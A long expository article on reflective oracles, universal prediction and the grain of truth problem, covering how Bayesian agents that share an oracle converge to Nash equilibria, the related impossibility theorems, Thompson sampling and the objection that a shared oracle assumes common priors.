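Leike and colleagues gave the first published proof of this theorem, which an earlier paper on reflective AIXI had stated but not proved. They point out that the resulting strategy is randomised. Every environment also has a deterministic best response, but a program with the oracle typically can't carry it out. To follow a rule such as "play a if the values are equal", the program would have to recognise when they are equal, and the query avoids the need for that.

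The two players from the first round of Matching Pennies can use this method against each other. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1 wins by matching, so heads is worth q to it and tails is worth 1 − q. The expression (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2 simplifies to q, so player 1 in effect asks the oracle whether player 2 is more likely than not to show heads. If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails, so player 2 would always show heads and q would be 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and by the same reasoning player 1 must also show heads half the time. Each program is therefore a best response to the other without running it.

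### A predictor that covers the whole class

So far the agent has known its opponents' strategies. An agent that doesn't know them needs a prediction based on all the strategies in the class. Its best response will also be in the class only if a program with access to O can compute that prediction.

If the prior weights add up to one, the ordinary mixture from the first section is enough. A program that can approximate each weight from below can then also bound it from above, by subtracting its lower bounds on the other weights from one. It can therefore estimate the weights, the mixture's probability for any history, and the prediction, which is the ratio of two such probabilities.

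However, the most common weights in this field add up to less than one. They favor simplicity by giving a hypothesis weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Finding K requires knowing which shorter programs eventually print a description, and some of them may still be running. A program can approximate each weight from below by finding shorter descriptions over time, but it can't compute the total of the weights, so it can't divide by that total to make them add up to one.

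With such weights, the weighted sum over strategies is only a semimeasure. A program with access to O can approximate the probability that this semimeasure assigns to any history from below. But the prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, which raises the same difficulty as in Solomonoff induction. Nobody has shown that a program with the oracle can produce outputs with the predicted probabilities. The oracle completes programs, so without such a program it cannot repair the semimeasure.

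Wyeth and colleagues construct a different program, Q, which refers to its own completed output. Let S(h) be the weighted sum's probability for a history h. Given h, the program Q outputs each possible next symbol x with probability

S(hx) / Q̄(h)

where hx is h followed by x, and Q̄(h) is the probability that Q's own completed predictions give to h. (For a strategy, "the probability of h" means the probability of the actions in h, given what the player observed.)

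The definition of Q is circular, but this is harmless because Q never runs itself. Q can obtain its own source code, as in the earlier self-referring examples. It then finds Q̄(h) by binary search, querying the oracle about Q at each shorter history within h and multiplying the resulting estimates. Since Q can estimate the denominator to any precision and approximate the numerator from below, it can also approximate the ratio from below. That is enough for a program to output symbols with the right probabilities, using coin tosses.

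The oracle then completes Q. Completion never lowers a probability, so Q's completed prediction for x is at least S(hx)/Q̄(h). Multiplying by Q̄(h) gives

Q̄(hx) ≥ S(hx).

S(hx) is in turn at least any given strategy's weight times the probability that strategy gives to hx. The completed program therefore dominates every strategy in the class and is itself a member. Q's output probabilities after a history h add up to S(h)/Q̄(h), which is never more than one because S(h) is at most Q̄(h).

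For example, suppose there were only two hypotheses: that every bit is 1, with weight 0.5, and that the bits are fair coin flips, with weight 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is unassigned. For the first bit, Q outputs 1 with probability 0.625 and 0 with probability 0.125. The oracle must divide the missing 0.25 between 1 and 0, so it may choose any cutoff from 0.625 to 0.875, such as 0.7. Weights this simple could be rescaled to sum to 1 instead, but Q works without knowing their total.

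If the first bit is 1, S gives the history 11 probability 0.5625 and the history 10 probability 0.0625. Q divides both by 0.7, so it outputs 1 with probability about 0.804 and 0 with probability about 0.089. However the oracle assigns the remaining probability, the completed predictor Q̄ gives 11 a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.804, or 0.5625, the same as S gives it. Q̄ never falls below the weighted sum, and the guarantees about prediction errors depend only on that. They therefore hold even though Q̄ is not quite the Bayesian mixture, which would predict a second 1 with probability 0.9 here.

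Hutter proved earlier that no computable predictor dominates all computable distributions. Q̄ does dominate them, so it must be one of the strategies in the reflective class that no ordinary program can carry out. Kusum observes that a deterministic oracle, such as a halting oracle, would not produce this result. A stronger oracle of that kind may let programs compute the old universal predictor, but it also enlarges the class, and the programs still cannot compute the universal predictor for the larger class.

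A program with the oracle can now look up the universal predictor's forecasts, so it can attempt the less-likely-bit trick from the first section. Let D be a program that queries the oracle on whether Q̄ gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1, then outputs the opposite of the reply. D is in the class with some weight w, so the predictor's total loss can exceed D's own by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, D's output is certain and adds more than one bit to the predictor's loss. When D generates the bits, the expected number of such rounds is therefore at most log₂(1/w). In every other round the forecast is exactly one half, and in nearly all of those the oracle's reply must be close to a fair coin toss. D's output is then close to a fair coin toss too, and no predictor could do much better than forecasting one half.

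Kusum proves that the same holds for any hypothesis built from the predictor's forecasts. If a program can compute the hypothesis from those forecasts, the hypothesis is already in the class. If that program is k bits long, the predictor's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most k bits plus a constant that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. So an agent can consider the possibility that someone else uses, modifies or deliberately contradicts its predictions.

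### The grain of truth

An agent predicts each opponent with a universal predictor such as Q̄. Since Q̄ is a strategy in the class, the agent can use O to estimate the environment formed by playing against copies of Q̄. The agent's best response to this environment is then also a strategy in the class. If every agent reasons this way, each plays a strategy that all the others' predictors dominate.

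With several opponents, the weights multiply. Suppose the first agent's predictor gives one opponent's strategy a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and another's a weight of 2⁻³⁰. Its probability for any history is at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the true one, because the game's own probabilities contribute the same factor to both. Over the whole game, the agent loses at most 50 bits compared with somebody who knew both strategies. Both conditions of the grain of truth problem hold for every choice of opponents from the class.

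The argument is shorter when the agent doesn't know the game. Its hypotheses are the environments in the reflective class, which includes its actual subjective environment. AIXI lacks a grain of truth when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power, but Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), stresses that an agent with this reflective class has one even then.

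*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which shares a co-author, Hutter, with the paper by Wyeth and colleagues, qualifies the claim. It states that the reflective class solves the general grain of truth problem for "decoupled" Bayesian agents, which do not regard themselves as part of the environment they are predicting. The agent's own strategy would not cancel without this separation. An agent that met an exact copy of itself would predict the copy's next move as it would anything else in its environment, and would not treat its own choice as evidence about that move. Game theory usually assumes this separation, as Kalai and Lehrer did, so it doesn't count against the claim to have solved their problem.

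The guarantee is very weak in quantitative terms, because a grain of truth can be any positive weight, however small. A program for a complete Bayesian agent has to describe the agent's prior, discounting and method of choosing actions. If the shortest such program were 10,000 bits long, an opponent with simplicity weights would give it a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and might predict the agent badly for thousands of rounds.

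### Different weights, one oracle

The proof lets each agent choose its own prior weights without revealing them. The construction of Q works for any weights that a program can approximate from below, provided they are positive for every strategy in the class and add up to at most one. Leike and colleagues likewise state their theorem for every such prior over environments.

An agent's weights affect how it plays, and the other agents have to predict its play. The weights come from a program that is part of the agent's own program. Suppose Alice uses simplicity weights, while Bob uses weights that strongly favour strategies resembling tit-for-tat. Bob's whole decision procedure, including his weights, is one program that consults O. Alice's hypothesis class contains every program that consults O, so it contains Bob's. It would still contain Bob's program if he had chosen his weights in some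 other computable way, though Alice might then give that program a higher or lower weight.

The difference in weights affects how quickly the agents learn. If Alice gives Bob's strategy a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a third agent, Carol, gives it 2⁻⁵, Alice can lose up to 40 extra bits predicting Bob, and Carol at most five. The average difference per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

The agents also don't have to know each other's goals. In the known games that Wyeth and colleagues consider, a player knows its own payoffs but may not know the others'. It assumes only that its opponents' strategies are in the class, not that its opponents play well, so knowing their payoffs wouldn't change its prior.

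The agents need to share only the oracle. The definition of the class refers to it, and it also completes the programs and breaks ties. If Bob's program consulted a different reflective oracle, Alice's class might not contain any program that behaves like his. So in Leike and colleagues' prior over the class, the weights are free, but the set of strategies that receive weight is fixed in advance. The theorem's truth does not depend on whether it is reasonable to expect agents to share an oracle.

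### What the later paper repaired

Leike and colleagues presented their 2016 paper as a formal solution to the full grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, say it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version. In that version, the players know which repeated game they are playing, and each has separate beliefs about every opponent's strategy. Leike and colleagues mostly studied unknown games. They defined the reflective class of environments, in which the game and the opponents form a single object, and said Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result followed immediately.

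Applying that result requires a class of strategies, a dominant strategy inside it, and a proof that the class also contains the best responses to this dominant strategy. The later paper supplies all three. It also drops Leike and colleagues' condition that every agent must know that all the others are Bayesian. This condition was unnecessary because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem only requires that the agents respond optimally to their own beliefs and that these beliefs contain a grain of truth.

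Another repair concerns the universal predictor. Leike and colleagues had already used its completed probabilities to update the weights, and noted that this isn't circular because it involves only shorter histories. But they described the mixture as "lower semicomputable" for a program with access to the oracle, and treated this as equivalent to such a program being able to generate it. That equivalence holds for ordinary programs but is less clear with a reflective oracle, because a program sees only individual replies and cannot directly read the probability of a particular reply. Wyeth and colleagues therefore distinguish the two notions and write out Q as an explicit algorithm.

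Weights that add up to less than one can be a problem for agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts on it for a while. If some of the weight is missing, the draw can fail and leave the agent with no instructions. A footnote in the 2016 paper calls the missing weight unimportant, which is true for the universal predictor, because of Q, but not for these agents. The later paper proves that a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling only for weights that it can estimate and that add up to one.

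Wyeth's forum post, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, presents the difference as smaller. It describes the new paper as basically a "journal version" of the earlier one, which mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that had been implicit, and adds that peer review was still under way. The post also corrects a slip in one of the appendix proofs, which mentions oracle access where there should be none. The repairs leave the central idea of the 2016 paper unchanged and its main constructions, including the query that breaks ties, almost unaltered, but they do change what the theorem covers. Players who know their repeated game, hold separate beliefs about each opponent and simply maximise their expected reward now have a proven grain of truth, which is the condition that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs.

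## What agents with a shared oracle learn to play

A player with a grain of truth learns to predict the others, but this leaves open how it will act on its predictions. Players who share a reflective oracle end up close to a Nash equilibrium, the outcome classical game theory predicts, although Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start by playing one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, but a player who has noticed that an opponent usually picks rock will pick paper.

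How close they get depends on what they know and how they choose their actions. A strategy is an ε-best response if its expected payoff is within ε of the highest a player could get against the others' actual strategies. If every player uses one, their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. The three results below assume that the players' strategies are programs with access to the same reflective oracle.

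| What the players know | The game | How they choose | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's programs | Any game that a program can run | Best response to the other programs | An exact Nash equilibrium from the first round |
| The game, but not each other's strategies | One round repeated forever, with all actions visible | Best response to a prior that dominates every strategy in the reflective class | Play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium |
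| Neither the game nor that other players exist | Any game that a program with the oracle can run | Thompson sampling | At late times, each player is very probably using an ε-best response |

### Players that know each other's programs

A player can construct a program for its best response if it has programs for the game and for its opponents' strategies. If all the players do this, the construction is circular, because Alice's best response depends on Bob's program and Bob's depends on Alice's. Wyeth and colleagues resolve this with the same self-reference technique as before. Each player's program writes out the source code of all the players' programs, including its own, then constructs a best response to the others and plays it. The program queries the oracle about the other programs instead of running them, so every step finishes.

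Each program is then an exact best response to the others. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning each strategy remains a best response even after moves that no player would actually make. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to punish an opponent when doing so would leave the punisher worse off. Leike and colleagues add that every computable game has such an equilibrium in limit-computable strategies, because some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

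These players have nothing to learn. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play.

### Bayesian players in a repeated game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about players who do have to learn, and who repeat the same round forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, holds separate beliefs about each opponent, and maximises its expected discounted reward. The theorem also requires absolute continuity, the slightly weaker form of the grain of truth.

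Under these conditions, each player's forecast of the entire future converges to the true probabilities. A strategy that is best against a nearly correct forecast is also nearly best against the truth, so the players approach an equilibrium.

The forecasts become accurate only about things that happen. If Alice never defects, she may remain wrong about how Bob would respond if she did. The theorem therefore compares the players' behaviour, not their full strategies, with an equilibrium. For every ε, there is almost surely a time after which the probabilities of future play are close to those of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

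Players with a shared oracle can meet the theorem's conditions by using universal predictors, as the previous section showed. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that such players converge in every computable repeated game without having to experiment.

The equilibrium is for the whole repeated game, which may have many equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with grim-trigger strategies, the players either both cooperate forever or both defect from some round on, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

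### Matching Pennies over many rounds

Matching Pennies is a harder test, because its players have to end up randomising. Each entry below gives player 1's reward, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains why neither player can stay far from 50/50. Either player can secure an expected reward of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin in every round. The two rewards always add to 1, so neither player can expect more than 0.5 + ε if both use ε-best responses.

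Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the current round makes up a tenth of the total. Suppose also that player 1 is about to show heads with probability 0.6. Player 2 could show tails now and toss fair coins from then on, which is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Player 2's actual strategy is worth at most 0.5 + ε and must come within ε of 0.51, so ε must be at least 0.005. If ε is only 0.001, both players' probabilities of heads must be between 0.48 and 0.52, by the same calculation.

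A Bayesian player can randomise only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected values. If heads is even slightly better, the player shows heads for certain. Play near 50/50 therefore requires exact ties in nearly every late round. Such ties look like an impossible coincidence when the player's prediction is an average over infinitely many hypotheses.

In matching pennies, players who share an oracle must each predict heads with probability one half once they know each other well enough. Suppose player 1 wants the coins to match, player 2 wants them to differ, and both care only about the current round. Suppose also that each currently gives 98 percent of its weight to the other's actual strategy. If player 1 predicted heads with probability above one half, it would show heads for certain. Player 2 would then predict heads with probability at least 0.98 and show tails for certain. But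 then player 1 could predict heads with probability at most 0.02, which is a contradiction. A prediction below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way, so player 1's prediction must be exactly one half, and so must player 2's.

Player 2's actual behaviour offsets the errors in player 1's other hypotheses. Suppose player 1 puts 98 percent of its weight on the correct hypothesis about player 2, and the other 2 percent on hypotheses that together predict heads with probability 0.7. For player 1's overall prediction of heads to be one half, player 2 must show heads with a probability b that satisfies 0.98b + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.5, which gives b ≈ 0.496. Player 2's two actions are also tied, so the oracle may answer player 2's tie-breaking query with any probability, including the one that produces this b. As player 1 learns more, b approaches one half.

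Completion can also produce a tie, and both the thesis and Wyeth and colleagues point to this mechanism. Suppose the programs that always answer contribute 0.49 to the probability player 1 assigns to heads and 0.48 to the probability it assigns to tails, and the remaining 0.03 of its weight is on programs that never answer after this history. The oracle can divide the 0.03 in any way. If it adds 0.01 to heads and 0.02 to tails, both predictions are exactly 0.5, and player 1 has no reason to prefer either side.

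The players' randomness thus comes from the oracle's replies to tied comparisons. A player that always showed heads in a tie would be just as rational given its beliefs. But such a deterministic strategy may lie outside the reflective class, in which case its opponent may not have a grain of truth about it. So the convergence result covers only Bayesian players who have the right beliefs and let the oracle break their ties.

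### Nachbar's theorem

Ties also explain why the result doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems. Nachbar's theorem, from papers of 1997 and 2005, applies to infinitely repeated games whose single round meets two conditions. First, no player has an action that is at least as good as its alternatives whatever the opponent does. Second, if players may not randomise, a player who reveals its action first can guarantee itself less than a player who sees the opponent's action before choosing. In Matching Pennies, which meets both conditions, a player who reveals its coin first can guarantee 0, while a player who sees the other coin first can guarantee 1.

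For these games, as Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem, no class of strategies has all of the following properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- Purity: there is a fixed ε above zero such that, for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions to which the randomised one gives a probability above ε.
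- Consistency: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

A rough argument for Matching Pennies shows the conflict. By consistency, player 1 has a nearly best response in the class, and by purity the class also contains a deterministic version of it. By caution and symmetry, the class contains a strategy for player 2 that computes the deterministic version's moves and beats it in every round. Player 1 must learn to predict that strategy. Once it can, the deterministic version is far from a best response, because it loses every round.

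The reflective class has every property except purity. Suppose all the programs are numbered T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and the possible actions are 0 and 1. Consider a strategy that in round t asks the oracle whether T_t is more likely than not to output 1 after the current history, then plays the opposite of the reply. If T_t is deterministic, the reply always matches its action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some T_t, so in round t it takes an action that this strategy plays with probability zero.

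The strategy is itself a program in the list, say number k. In round k it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer, so it must play 0 and 1 with equal probability, like the contrary program in the section on how the oracle works.

Purity requires a player who is indifferent between two actions to settle on one. The player loses nothing by doing so, but a program with a reflective oracle generally can't tell when it is indifferent. One premise of Nachbar's theorem is therefore false of such programs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

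### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young's 2001 argument concerns the ties themselves. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the players' payoffs. In the games they consider, the players then almost surely neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In Matching Pennies, the reasoning is that rational players randomise only if their two actions have exactly equal values. After a random change to the payoffs, a tie has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If they could predict each other, one would exploit the other's predictable choice, and the other would respond. So they must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

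Wyeth and colleagues first reply that the theorem needs payoffs that can be arbitrary real numbers. Programs with access to the oracle can compute only countably many payoffs, and any countable set has probability zero under a continuous distribution. The convergence results therefore don't cover almost any of the games that Foster and Young's procedure generates. Wyeth and colleagues thus accept the theorem but limit where it applies. The limit seems mild, because rounding the payoffs to a million decimal places gives a game that a program can run.

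They also reply that the argument about ties fails for the games that remain. Suppose player 1 gets 1 for matching on heads but only 0.98 for matching on tails. Its actions tie if it predicts heads with probability 0.98/1.98, or about 0.495. The players' predictions depend on the oracle's replies and completions, which can move a prediction to exactly 0.98/1.98 just as they moved it to exactly one half. A tie can therefore still occur after the payoffs change, and it need not be a coincidence, contrary to Foster and Young's reasoning.

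### Why Bayesian players can fail in unknown games

The players so far have known which game they are playing. A Bayesian player who lacks that knowledge may never converge to an equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give the example of two agents playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, so they are far from an equilibrium.

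Both agents can be Bayes-optimal if they have what Leike and colleagues call dogmatic priors. Suppose the second agent is 90 percent sure that if it ever shows tails, it will get no reward again. Showing tails is then worth at most 0.1 to it, while always showing heads is worth about a third, so it keeps showing heads. As long as it does, the punishment hypothesis and the true hypothesis make the same predictions, and their relative weights never change. The agent predicts everything it sees perfectly but never learns that it is wrong about tails. A player who knew the game would have ruled out this punishment from the start.

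Less extreme priors don't solve the problem. The thesis presents a theorem by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau about Bayesian agents with a prior over a class that contains all computable environments. For any such agent, there is an environment in which its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 below the best achievable from some time on.

In Orseau's construction, one action reliably gives a reward of 0.5, and another leads through a long stretch with no reward. The agent may try the second action a few times, but eventually it decides that its current strategy is good enough and permanently stops exploring. Another environment looks identical up to that point, but then the second action becomes much more rewarding, and the agent never discovers the change.

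In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who share an oracle converge to a Nash equilibrium. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre in Oxford, was therefore too broad when it summarised Leike and colleagues' work as showing that the Bayes-optimal policy "generally does not converge to a Nash equilibrium", without specifying that the game is unknown.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true. It then updates its weights and draws again. The agent with the dogmatic prior would draw a hypothesis without the punishment about one time in ten. It would then show tails and win a round, which would refute the hypothesis that it would never be rewarded again.

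The agent follows each draw for an effective horizon, the number of rounds after which only a small fraction of the total discounted weight remains. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the last and the fraction is one percent, the horizon is 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time. Long commitments matter because some discoveries take many exploratory steps in a row, and an agent that changed its mind after every step might never reach the end of Orseau's unrewarding stretch.

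The thesis proves that an agent using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in every environment in the agent's class, the expected gap between its value and the best value still achievable approaches zero.

An informal argument shows why. Some hypotheses predict more reward than the agent can get. When the agent acts on one, it gets less than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight. Other hypotheses predict too little reward, and the agent may learn nothing by acting on them. But the true hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so the agent still draws it occasionally. It then gets more reward than the pessimistic hypotheses predicted, and they lose weight too. This argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic environments. With random rewards, a bad result may just be bad luck, so the full proof uses different statistical methods.

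The result for one agent extends easily to many. If the game and the other players' strategies are programs with access to the oracle, each agent's subjective environment belongs to the reflective class of environments. Each agent therefore learns to act nearly optimally in its environment, which means that for every ε > 0, the probability that it is playing an ε-best response to the others converges to one.

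The agents may discount rewards differently and draw new hypotheses at different times. They can play a single infinitely long game with no repeated rounds. Wyeth and colleagues use a limit-computable oracle, and prior weights of the kind that Thompson sampling needs, to obtain a fixed set of limit-computable strategies that approach equilibrium in every computable game.

The earlier calculation also applies to Matching Pennies, so both agents end up close to 50/50 in most rounds. Some of their randomness now comes from drawing hypotheses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to the thesis, the agents may not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

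The guarantee allows agents to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as these become less and less likely. In an example from the thesis, an agent makes the same kind of mistake infinitely often with probability one. The agents also don't generally reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, because they never learn how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

A more serious problem is that asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it can still do after its past actions. Suppose the dogmatic agent was right that showing tails ends all reward. An agent using Thompson sampling would soon show tails. From then on, every strategy earns nothing, so the agent counts as optimal. In games with traps of this kind, the agents may reach an equilibrium only after they have lost the chance to earn any reward.

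### The cost of exploration

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raises a related objection. She accepts that reflective oracles are significant progress, but points out that Thompson sampling must sacrifice many horizons before it converges. She would prefer a tamer form of exploration, and expects one to be possible under some assumptions.

An example from the thesis shows how large the sacrifice can be. An agent faces 101 slot machines. It knows that the first pays 0.99 per round, one of the others pays 1, and the other 99 pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent always uses the first machine and earns 0.01 less per round than the best machine would pay, a loss of 1 over 100 rounds. An agent using Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other machines before it finds the best one. Even if it draws a new hypothesis after every round, it loses about 50 over the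 same 100 rounds, and afterwards it earns only 0.01 more per round than the Bayesian agent. If it followed each hypothesis for a horizon of 44 rounds, it could spend about 2,200 rounds without any reward.

Later work answers Kosoy's objection for known repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian players converge there without deliberate exploration.

For unknown games, the objection largely stands. The convergence theorem allows any strategy that is asymptotically optimal in mean and that a program with the oracle can carry out, so a gentler method could replace Thompson sampling. One candidate is BayesExp, which acts Bayes-optimally except during separate phases of exploration. But the known guarantee for BayesExp covers only its average performance over time, which doesn't imply the kind of optimality the theorem requires. The thesis also gives an example in which any agent that learns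 to act optimally throughout the class must explore for an entire effective horizon infinitely often, though a better method might choose these periods more carefully.

The thesis does show that the average loss per round from Thompson sampling approaches zero if the discount function is suitable and the environment is recoverable, meaning that past mistakes matter less and less. Recoverability is a strong assumption when the discount factor is constant, because the agent's horizon never grows, so it has no more time to recover from late mistakes than from early ones. None of these results establishes how many rounds the agents need, and according to the thesis, the usual kind of bound on that number is impossible for environments this general.

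## The case that a shared oracle assumes the agreement it should explain

The players in the previous section approach equilibrium because they learn to predict each other, and they can do so because their programs consult the same reflective oracle. One objection is that this assumption already contains much of the agreement the theory should explain, since players who have never met would need to have the same infinitely detailed oracle before the first round.

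### What the players must have in common

Players who share an oracle share its reply probability for every query. These probabilities determine which hypotheses the players have, how every program that might not answer is completed, and how often a player picks each action when two are tied. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. The players may still differ in their prior weights, their payoffs and how they discount the future.

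Giving each player its own reflective oracle is not enough. Players with different oracles still have every computable strategy among their hypotheses, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other strategy is in the hypothesis class of every reflective oracle. But a Bayesian player consults its oracle to choose its actions, so its strategy may not be among the other player's hypotheses.

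Two players who agree on everything else can still make different predictions if their oracles complete programs differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have seen the same history and now give the same weight to every program. The programs that answer contribute 0.25 to the probability that a third player will choose action A next, and 0.55 to the probability of action B. The remaining 0.2 of the weight is on programs that never answer after this history. If Alice's oracle completes all of these with A and Bob's completes them all with B, Alice predicts A with probability 0.45 and Bob predicts it with probability 0.25.

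### Common priors in economics

Economists have long debated a similar assumption. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi published papers on games in which the players lack information about each other. Most later work on such games gives the players a common prior, which is a single probability distribution over every possible state of the world, including what each player observes. Players with a common prior can have different beliefs only if they have observed different things.

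A shared oracle requires less agreement about probabilities than a common prior does. In an earlier example, Alice gave Bob's strategy a prior weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and Carol gave it 2⁻⁵. Under a common prior, they would have to give it the same weight.

This difference matters for a well-known objection to common priors. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that players with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If they all know each other's probabilities for an event, all know that they know them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. Yet apparently rational people often disagree in public, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, considers this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption. He also asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Players who share an oracle can have their own probabilities,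 and they can disagree openly even with the same information.

The usual defence of common priors does not carry over to oracles. Hanson (2006) attributes to Aumann the argument that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, and notes that Morris and others are not persuaded. Even if the argument is correct, it gives players no reason to use the same oracle. Every reflective oracle is right about the programs that consult it, but the definition sometimes leaves the oracle's output open, as it does for a program that never answers. In those cases the players have no fact to discover, so two perfectly rational players could have different oracles.

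The gap between the two assumptions may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose the players in a finite model have different priors but give positive probability to the same states. For any situation in this model, one can build another finite model, with a common prior, in which each player has the same beliefs as in the original about the facts, about the other players' beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level. Up to that level, a common prior therefore implies only that the players agree about what is possible. This result does not apply directly to reflective classes, which are infinite, but it suggests that fixing the hypothesis class is a substantial assumption even if the weights are free.

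Economists have still obtained results without assuming common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* aims to show that dropping the assumption does not mean "anything can happen". The same may be true of dropping the shared oracle, at least for players who meet repeatedly and can learn from what they see.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

A one-round game leaves no time for learning, so it isolates what the oracle contributes. In an invented example, two players each choose A or B, and they want to make the same choice, preferably A.

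| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player plays A with probability a, then A is worth 2a and B is worth 1 − a, so A is better when a is above 1/3. Each player's program queries the oracle on whether the other player's program outputs A with probability above 1/3, then plays A if the reply is yes and B if it is no.

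Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play A. The oracle's replies must be consistent with both:

- If a₂ is above 1/3, the oracle always replies yes to player 1, so a₁ is 1. The oracle must then always reply yes to player 2 as well, so a₂ is 1.
- If a₂ is below 1/3, the oracle always replies no to player 1, so a₁ is 0. By the same reasoning, a₂ is 0.
- If a₂ is exactly 1/3, the oracle may give player 1 a random reply. But a₁ must also be exactly 1/3, because otherwise a₂ would be 0 or 1.

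| Oracle's replies to both players | What the players do | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Both play A | 2 |
| Always no | Both play B | 1 |
| Yes with probability 1/3, independently | Each plays A with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |

These are the game's three Nash equilibria. The two programs query the oracle only about each other, so by the extension result described earlier, each set of replies is part of some complete reflective oracle. Players who all use the same oracle will play an equilibrium, but the definition of a reflective oracle allows the equilibrium that pays 2/3 as well as the one that pays 2.

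Fallenstein and colleagues proved the general result in 2015. For every Nash equilibrium of a one-round game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players choose their actions with exactly the equilibrium probabilities. Their players compare the values of two actions by a query at threshold 1/2, as in the tie-breaking method described earlier. If we halve the payoffs in this game so that they lie between 0 and 1, the program in the query outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75a, which is above 1/2 exactly when a is above 1/3.

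The payoff in the third row of the table is so low because the oracle replies to each player independently, which leads them to choose differently four times in nine. If both received the same random reply, they would always match and would average 4/3. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light is a familiar example. Aumann argued in 1987 that rational Bayesian players will play a correlated equilibrium, but as Hedoin emphasises in a 2016 working paper, that argument depends on the disputed assumption of a common prior. A reflective oracle sends the players no shared signal and coordinates them only because they have the same reply probabilities from the start.

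The oracle's role in choosing equilibria was clear early on. In November 2014, a commenter on the forum post about truth predicates, from which reflective oracles developed, asked whether bargaining problems would be "outsourced" to the oracle. Benya_Fallenstein, who wrote the post, answered that "the question of what equilibrium gets played gets outsourced to the oracle". Fallenstein added that an oracle does not quite correspond to a method of choosing equilibria, because two methods that choose the same equilibrium would give the same replies.

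Bargaining shows why the choice of oracle can be contentious. Suppose two players each demand a whole number of dollars from a pot of ten. They get what they demand if the total is at most ten, and otherwise they get nothing. Any pair of positive demands that add up to ten is an equilibrium, so one oracle can lead the players to split the money equally, while another leads to nine dollars for player 1 and one dollar for player 2. Both players are rational in either case, since even a player who gets one dollar cannot do better against an opponent who demands nine.

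### Two oracles in one game

Suppose the players in the A/B game have different reflective oracles. Player 1's oracle replies yes to both programs, and player 2's oracle replies no to both.

Player 1 queries its oracle about player 2's program, gets the reply yes, and plays A. Player 2 queries its own oracle about player 1's program, gets the reply no, and plays B. Both get 0, though each was certain that the other would play the same action. If each had tossed a fair coin instead, they would have averaged 0.75.

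Neither oracle gave an incorrect answer about programs that consult it. If player 2's program had used player 1's oracle, it would have played A. Each player knew the other's full program but was wrong about which oracle it would consult.

A more careful player might consider that the other could have a different oracle. Player 1 would then have to predict the choice of a player 2 who may be equally careful, and player 2 would have to do the same for player 1. The players would again be predicting each other's predictions, the problem the shared oracle was supposed to solve.

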